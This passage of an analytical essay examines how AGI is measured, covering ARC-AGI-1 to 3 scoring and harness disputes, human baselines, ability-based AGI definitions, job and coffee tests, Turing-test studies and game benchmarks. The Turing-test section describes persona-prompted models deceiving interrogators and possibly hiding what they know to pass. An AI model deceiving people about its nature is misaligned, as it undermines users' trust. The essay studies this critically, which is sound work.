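NVARC won the 2025 competition at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that it combined test-time training with a large amount of artificially generated practice material. They also describe a much smaller system, CompressARC, which may be closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It has about 76,000 parameters, where large language models have billions. It starts with random values for these parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. CompressARC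 solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This matches the score of the 2020 brute-force search, but CompressARC had almost no earlier experience beyond some assumptions about grids built into its design.

The best models now score close to the maximum on both tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives that model a verified 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. Frontier models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $17 a puzzle and thought $2 to $5 would be possible, so high cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss the machine results on ARC-AGI-1. However, the foundation cautions that models have probably absorbed a lot of ARC material in training.

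### Objections and replies

One objection is that a test built on human priors measures how human a system is. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible agent, but Chollet rejects this. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, much as a fit person can run, swim and climb but could not survive on Venus. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Since every intelligence has a limited scope, he thinks we have to choose which scope to test, and human tasks are the only one we can assess sensibly at present.

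This is a good reason to use human priors in a test of human-like intelligence. It also limits what we can learn from the test about other kinds of intelligence. An agent that reasoned well but didn't see the world as made up of objects could fail every puzzle.

A second objection is that ARC uses a single format. Chollet expected that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations, because people's scores on similar tests predict their success elsewhere. But that correlation was found in people, and the same inference can fail badly for machines, as it did with chess, a comparison Chollet raised himself. He called his claims highly speculative and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might exist. In the test's defence, he argued that the puzzles are varied and handmade, so no single program generates them all, and that public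 competitions would quickly expose shortcuts. The 2020 competition did quickly expose them, but the designers did not publish a replacement until March 2025.

Language models also usually receive the grids as rows of numbers, while people see coloured pictures. In the invented test above, square 3 is above the raised 5, with one empty cell between them. In the text version they are eight places apart, and on a grid 30 cells wide they would be 60 places apart. A model could fail because it misread the columns, even if it reasons well. Keya Hu and colleagues raise this objection in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025).

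Chollet's paper gives a partial answer, since it defines the grids as arrangements of symbols, with colours added to make them easier to see. A computer that receives the symbols has all the information, but it may not be able to use it easily, and some competitors gave their models special components for handling two dimensions. Researchers can measure how much the format matters by setting the same puzzles in both forms, as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does with models and people. Models have since scored highly despite the text format, but the low scores of earlier models remain hard to interpret.

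### Did ARC-AGI-1 detect the arrival of reasoning models?

ARC Prize claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show exactly when, in late 2024, AI moved beyond memorisation. The best evidence is the contrast between o3 and earlier language models. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold in between. Within months, o3 reached 75.7%. Chollet called this a step change, and greater scale alone does not explain it.

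The timing fits less well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It solved 18% of the semi-private puzzles, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. On the larger public set, both scored 21%. Someone following only ARC-AGI-1 would not have noticed the arrival of reasoning models until o3, three months later.

Other methods had also improved scores sharply before o3. Test-time training had raised the record from 33% to 55.5%. The programmer Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write thousands of programs for each puzzle and checking them against the examples. GPT-4o alone scored 5%, so most of his result came from the search around the model.

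o3's training also complicates the comparison. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Chollet said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the puzzles are meant for it. But a fair test of whether reasoning made the difference would compare o3 with a similar model that had the same training but answered without reasoning at length.

ARC-AGI-1 registered a large change in AI systems' ability to solve unfamiliar grid puzzles, but it was much less clear at the time how far the change extended beyond them. ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports that a version of o3 released by OpenAI in 2025 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although the new puzzles used the same grids, colours and priors as ARC-AGI-1.

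## How does ARC-AGI-3 score learning in unfamiliar games, and what do its results show?

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests solvers on unfamiliar games and gives higher scores to those that need fewer moves. Solvers must gather their own evidence by playing. The first two ARC-AGI tests gave every solver the same examples, so they could not measure which solvers could learn from fewer examples. The best AI model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at release, but by November 2026 several models scored above 97%.

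### The games

Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, click a cell or undo the last move, though the available actions vary by game. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions are no advantage. Players know which actions are available, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic rules, and later levels combine these with new ones. One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, so a player has to work out how to deal with the guards as well as find a way through. The designers publish only four-character codes as names for the games, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

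The games rely on the same Core Knowledge priors as the earlier puzzles, including simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore, learn how the game works, decide on a goal and plan how to reach it.

The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and share few mechanics with them, which limits the value of practising on the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games, and the scores below come from those 55 unless stated otherwise.

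### How the designers tested for novelty and luck

Each new game had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. The designers considered two of their own games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

This is a lenient test. Suppose the shortest solution to each game is 200 lines long, or 400 in total. The games would fail the test only if a single 200-line program could solve both, which is possible only if the second game adds nothing to the solution of the first. If the solutions shared three quarters of their code, the combined program would take 250 lines and the games would count as distinct. Real programs are seldom as short as they could be, so the check may catch somewhat more than this in practice. It also compares the games only with one another, not with existing video games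 that a language model may have read about at length.

To rule out lucky wins, the designers had programs play at random for up to a million moves and required that they beat no level after the first. They also mapped a level's possible states and the moves between them to calculate or estimate a random player's chance of winning, which they limited to 1 in 10,000. They tolerate some luck on opening levels. For example, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of beating the first level of the public game ls20.

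These checks rule out luck but not systematic search. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 competition for the preview games, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on the hidden games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both this program and the runner-up, Blind Squirrel, as searches that tried as much as possible in the hope of finding a win. The scoring is meant to penalise such methods by counting moves.

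### From moves to a score

If an agent finishes a level in a moves, and the human baseline for that level is h moves, then

level score = (h / a)², with h / a limited to 1.15

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

where S₁ is the score on the first level, S₂ the score on the second, and so on up to the last level, n. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score also cannot exceed the share of the total weight that belongs to the finished levels. The total is the average over all games.

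Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. The designers square the ratio of human moves to agent moves because an agent that needed twice as many moves as a person would get half the credit without squaring, which they thought too generous.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 moves each, and an agent finishes three of them in 10, 20 and 40 moves.

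| Level | Weight | Moves | Level score | Added to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.67% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 4/15 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| **Game score** | | | | **11.25%** |

The agent completes 60% of the levels but scores 11.25%. It would score 18.3% without the squaring, and 35% if the levels also counted equally. An agent can therefore complete some levels and still score very low. For example, if every game had six levels, an agent that finished only the first level of each, using four times as many moves as a human, would score about 0.3%.

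*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the bonus for beating the baseline. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132%. Its text gives the maximum as 115%, as does ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced the bonus. An agent that easily beats the baseline on the first four of five levels but needs twice the baseline on the fifth would score 96.5% by the formula, 85% by the text and 75% with no bonus.

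On either reading, an agent can score 100% without matching human efficiency on every level. It could take four times as many actions as the baseline on the first level and make up for it by comfortably beating the baseline on the other four. ARC Prize wrote that a score of 100% means human-level efficiency or better on every level, but this was true only before it introduced the bonus.

To save money, the testers also stop an agent once it has used five times the human baseline number of moves on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because such a slow level would earn less than 4% anyway. That holds for an agent that stays slow, but not for one that explores slowly at first and then understands the game completely. Suppose an agent needs 60 moves to understand an opening level with a ten-move baseline, then plays the other four levels at the human baseline. It would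 score about 93.5% without the limit, but it scores zero because the limit stops it before it reaches the later levels.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen. For every level, ARC Prize ranked the people who completed it by how many moves they made. The human baseline was originally the second-best player's number of moves. By April 2026, ARC Prize had changed it to the median, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people completed the level.

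ARC Prize made the change because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonably tough standard. By its account, the new baseline and the bonus together change scores by about half a percentage point. The effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player took 8 moves and the median player took 12, the score of an agent that also took 12 would rise from 44% to 100%.

The change also affected the first published results. In March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. In the April edition of *ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 fell to 0.20%. An easier baseline cannot lower a score, so something else must have changed too. The order of the models meant very little at scores this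 low.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people, working independently, finished every level of each game. As with ARC-AGI-2, this figure results from how the designers chose the games. They tried out 414 candidates and kept 135, revising or leaving out any game that too few people could finish.

Individual testers are much less successful. ARC Prize published 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower. OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. This can be higher than the 42% completion rate because unfinished games still earn some credit.

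These figures may underestimate what people can do. Testers received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished, so they could earn more by abandoning a hard game and starting another. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although testers had at least twenty. ARC Prize excluded sessions that testers rushed through with little effort, but more patient testers might still have given up on hard games.

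The payments also rewarded people for finishing, regardless of how many moves they used. A person who presses keys quickly to see what happens may finish sooner than one who thinks before each move. Some people did replay levels to use fewer moves, but most had little reason to, so the baseline probably allows more moves than ordinary players would need at their best.

### The scores since release

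The scores rose from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months. This table gives the main steps:

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | OpenAI | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | OpenAI | September | 99.9% |
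| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | November | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 100% |

Scores rose slowly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Around that time, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one turn to the next, so later gains may not be due only to better models. Claude Opus 5 was the first model to score above 25%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The testers had time to try only one of its settings, so it might have scored higher at another.

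The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for GPT-6 Astra, 99.95%, is the one achieved with the more helpful harness, so the other recent scores probably come from similarly helpful harnesses. The scores are also too close together to rank the models, since each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 percentage points.

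Models that do well on the older grid puzzles can still do poorly at the games. In the same table, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 90.2%, 61.4% and 10.1% on the same three tests. The games therefore required something that high scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not guarantee, though part of the gap could come from the harness.

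Once a model reaches the maximum score, ARC-AGI-3 can't measure further improvement. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) contrasts the new model's perfect score with complaints that it gets stuck in loops and interrupts long tasks with odd questions. It also scored 53 on an index of programming ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra. The unchanged programming score is a weak argument against ARC-AGI-3, because GPT-6 Astra already had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains on tests of professional and scientific work. The complaints do show that a model can get a perfect score and still behave clumsily in ordinary use.

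Independent developers enter a separate competition with tight limits on computing, and must publish their methods to win prizes. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize, for entries up to the end of June, to The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs. It uses a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python programs, much like an earlier harness from Duke University.

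### The dispute over the harness

A language model remembers nothing from earlier moves unless the harness sends it that information again. ARC Prize originally wanted its official scores to reflect as little outside help as possible, so its harness gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Each turn, the harness sent the model a record of the game so far, including the model's own earlier replies.

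The harness did not, however, return the private reasoning that a model writes before each reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on every move, since it could see its earlier moves but not its reasons for them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell only about 42 screens would fit, while a single level can take people about 50 moves.

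OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private working available on later turns. Compaction replaces the older part of a long record with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this result with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 was tested on the private games, which are harder, and OpenAI ran the Sol test itself. Although the run shows that the settings greatly helped Sol, it does not establish which model is better.

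Chollet replied that a harness must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considers general settings fair if all of a company's customers can use them, even though models from different companies then play under somewhat different conditions. He requires testers to report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took his reply to concede that ARC Prize's own test had put Sol at a disadvantage.

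ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works on a problem before it answers:

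| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The runs with the Adapter were also cheaper, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. Reasoning effort hardly affected the score with the Adapter. It made a large difference with the Standard harness, although models scored higher with effort set to "none" than to "low". One possible explanation, which ARC Prize does not test, is that a model set to "none" reasons in its visible replies, which the Standard harness carries forward, whereas "low" moves some of that reasoning into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

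Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasises the bottom row. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so she concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. She also points out that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses.

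Other critics, in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, object that rival developers have no access to the Adapter. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that both runs used the same model and differed in how much of its own thinking it could keep, much as a person remembers what they have just tried. The article exaggerates slightly in saying that the Standard harness removed memory after every move, because Astra could keep notes.

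The comparison with people supports using the Adapter, because human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and making them forget it would not be fairer. The Adapter also contains no strategy for the games. Sol reached only 38.3% with the same features, on easier games, so the features alone probably can't explain a score close to the maximum. Most of the remaining difference is therefore probably due to the models.

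The Standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, including those from different companies. With it, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold rise in two months. Astra's score of 99.9% better describes what it can do with its memory intact. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. In its view, a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with the Standard harness.

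### How efficiently Astra played

With the Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that advanced models tend either to remain stuck or to play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped the rules. It had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. If this finding is right, the scores of these models depend mainly on how many levels they finish, and the squared penalty matters less than the designers intended.

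The testers had no financial reason to save moves, so the comparison needs some caution. But a person who wasted moves would still have to discover the rules, and Astra discovered them with little experience of each game. A brute-force search could not have discovered them in half as many moves as the testers used.

Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" listed a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Notes like this are better evidence than the score that Astra had worked out the rules, because they link specific controls to their effects before Astra makes the moves. However, they come from public games, which Astra's developers could have studied.

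ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers did not even have a notepad.

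### What the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, internal retries or tool use. A model that has worked out the rules can therefore try millions of moves in a simulation and make only the best ones in the game. *ARC-AGI-3* presents moves as one convenient measure of data, time, computing and risk. This works well for data and risk, since every move exposes the player to the game, but it barely measures computing.

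ARC Prize reports cost separately from the score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human players cost about $13 per attempt plus $5 per success, or roughly $35 per finished game at the success rate on the public set. Astra was thus about ten times as expensive, and a score based on cost would have put it well behind people.

The score also does not account for what a player knew beforehand. It approximates the experience in Chollet's formula that a player gains during the game, but not priors or earlier experience. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect how commercial models were trained.

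ARC-AGI-3 gives no separate credit for learning that carries over from one game to the next, because testers score each game by itself and average the results. An agent that improved steadily from the first game to the last could get the same total as one that played at the same level throughout. Harlow's monkeys would get no separate credit for forming a learning set. The test does reward learning within a game, because later levels build on earlier ones and count more toward the score.

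Every game also has a fixed goal chosen by its designers. The player has to discover this goal but does not have to decide what is worth doing. The games follow fixed rules, involve no chance, and wait indefinitely for the next move. Much of what people use their intelligence for, such as running a business or choosing a research problem, has none of these features.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

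When OpenAI launched Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and "a meaningful step change", but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI.

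ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games have a narrow format, predictable rules and definite endings, so they cannot represent the complexity of the real world. The foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself.

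ARC Prize had presented its human data as proof that AGI did not yet exist. This is consistent with its position that success in the games would not prove AGI, as long as success is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Without that distinction, a sceptic might suspect ARC Prize of moving the goalposts.

It is harder to decide how much success to require. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games, and Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness falls well short of that. But OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%, on easier games and with a working memory. A pass mark above 62.7% would also exclude many of the people ARC Prize tested.

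## Can human abilities, jobs or games supply the standard?

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language, cultural knowledge and almost everything else that people learn after early childhood. Other designers have based their tests on those things, using the abilities that psychologists measure, the jobs people do, their conversations and the games they play for fun. This gives designers a practical way to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count, which universal intelligence could not provide. But their decisions depend on which people they have in mind.

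### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this definition into a score, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. The theory arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly for a detail, at the bottom.

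The researchers chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. Testers set tasks for the narrow abilities within each one. To test working memory, a tester might give the system a short list of digits, ask for a series of changes to it and check the final list. The researchers did not fix a set of questions, so anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train a system on the questions, but two testers could give the same system different scores.

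| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

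Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, so even a perfect mathematician can earn only 10 points for mathematics. But equal weights are still a judgement about what matters. Speed, which includes how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer, counts as much as reasoning.

Some psychologists argue that the theory's broad abilities explain little about people once the general factor is accounted for. The theory may also not carry over to machines, because psychologists found the broad abilities by studying how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. In language models' scores, for example, Ilić and Gignac found only a general factor and a single blend of knowledge and reading, not separate factors for the four broad abilities they had expected. It is therefore safer to treat the ten abilities as a list of things that educated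 people can do than as a list of the parts of a mind.

### How an average can hide a missing ability

GPT-5 scored 57% despite getting zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The geometric mean allows less of this compensation. It is the square root of the product of two scores, or the tenth root of the product of ten.

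| Scores on two abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% |

By this rule GPT-5 should score zero, because multiplying by zero gives zero. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. The score depends heavily on that number. Using a number a hundred times smaller would give about 10%, and using 1% of full marks would give about 39%.

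Fourati prefers to average over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to means stricter than the geometric. This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and he points out that 24% is closer to those scores than the arithmetic mean is. This is weak support for his method, because a share of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are not on the same scale.

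His objection is sound, but the geometric mean has the opposite fault of letting one ability dominate the result. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points and its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 54%. The choice of mean also doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the original definition, because either mean reaches 100% only when every ability does. It affects only how far from AGI a system appears to be, and the ten separate scores are more informative about that than any average.

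### DeepMind's levels and profiles

In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels that rates a system's performance separately from its generality. An emerging AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A competent AGI does better than at least half of skilled adults, an expert one better than 90%, a virtuoso one better than 99% and a superhuman one better than all of them. As Aguilera Briones notes, the leading language models of the time counted as emerging, and no public system had reached the competent level. The scale specified how well a system had to perform but did not include a set of tasks.

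A later paper from the company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), tries to fill this gap. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. Mathematics and reading, which together make up a fifth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, are not separate faculties.

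In this procedure, testers first give the system private tasks for each faculty, checked by an independent party. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they report the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. They do not calculate an overall score, which avoids the dispute about means.

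Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample, but most people in the sample would not meet that condition themselves. If people's scores on the faculties follow a normal distribution and correlate with one another at 0.5, which is typical of mental tests, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten.

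The main weakness is that the tests are incomplete. The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems and identifies large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. It also recommends testing a whole system with its built-in tools, although by its own account this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

### Jobs, coffee and university

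Other proposals test machines on what people do, rather than on a list of abilities. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. It would measure progress by the share of people's ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson hoped for a single system that could learn many jobs, but a large collection of specialised programs could achieve the same share.

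Nobody has run the whole test, but researchers test AI systems on tasks taken from jobs. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, publishes results for Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long professional tasks with checkable outcomes. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 38.2%, and GPT-6 Astra has 34.2%. Surge AI, a similar company, has a test of professional spreadsheet work called GDP.xlsx, on which Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3% and Astra scores 22.9%. Both leading models are newer than Astra, which OpenAI described as the state of the art in professional work at its launch in September 2026.

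A pass rate on tasks doesn't measure the share of jobs a system could do, because most jobs involve many tasks that depend on one another. If a system completed 95% of tasks correctly and its failures were independent, it would complete twenty in a row correctly only 36% of the time. Interpreting a pass rate also requires knowing how qualified people do on the same tasks. A score of 38% would be excellent if they passed 40%, but poor if they passed 95%.

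Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a test in which a robot must enter an ordinary American home and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the coffee maker, the coffee and a mug. Anyone with a suitable robot and a willing household could run the full test. Developers have demonstrated parts of it. In 2024, a humanoid robot from Figure AI operated a coffee-pod machine after learning from videos. In 2025, a robot arm at the University of Edinburgh made coffee from spoken instructions and adjusted when things in the kitchen changed. Neither robot had to find its way around an unfamiliar home.

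The coffee test covers a single chore, so a company could train a robot to pass it by using data from thousands of kitchens, without giving the robot general intelligence. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the test requires physical ability. A paralysed person cannot make the coffee, which is a good reason for Hendrycks and colleagues to leave physical skills out of their definition.

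The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as human students do and earn a degree. The examinations are easy to run, and some current systems would pass them easily. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems far harder than those in an ordinary degree. It is harder to test whether a system can attend classes, work with other students for several years and use in the third year what it learned in the first.

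Those harder parts matter because a language model may have learned the whole syllabus in training. It could then earn top marks without learning anything at university, much as the flawless agent C in the earlier example could solve ten problems without improving. A useful version of the student test would have to teach the system something it did not know when it enrolled.

### Conversation with strangers

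Turing's imitation game does not require a fixed list of topics, and Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it under controlled conditions in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The researchers prompted some of the models to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They analysed 1,023 games.

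| AI system | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they were more likely to judge it human than the actual person. This was a clear advance on the result of a simpler test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), where interrogators spoke to only one partner and judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

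Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can take a person's place in conversation without anyone noticing, which also makes it a measure of deception. They did not present the 2025 result as proof of general intelligence. Even Chen and colleagues, who believe current systems are generally intelligent, do not rest that claim on any single test.

The results themselves give good reasons for caution, because general ability was not the main thing that separated the winners from the losers. GPT-4.5's rate doubled when it was given the persona prompt, which changed only how it presented itself. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at almost everything but fooled no more people.

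The interrogators also did little to test intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned the style of the messages. A partner who didn't know something that any AI should know was usually the person, so ignorance was one of the more accurate signs. A model may therefore have to hide what it knows to pass. Jones and Bergen (2023) had already concluded in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass.

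These weaknesses come more from five-minute games with casual interrogators than from Turing's idea, because experts with several hours could ask much more probing questions.

### From single games to many games

Games have clear rules and scores, so players are easy to compare. But a program that wins at one game shows only the specialised intelligence that game needs, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. Researchers therefore began to test programs on many games.

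The general game playing competition, which began in 2005, gave each program the complete rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language shortly before play, so programmers could not tailor their entries to the game. However, the programs did not have to discover the rules, and they could get good results with a general method of searching through possible moves.

Atari video games became the next standard. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat a human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set. It learned from the screen and the score, but it trained separately for each game. The last game in which it passed the baseline, a skiing game, took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of continuous play. The human baseline came from a tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Agent57 showed that one learning method could produce skill at many games,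 but it learned far less efficiently than people do.

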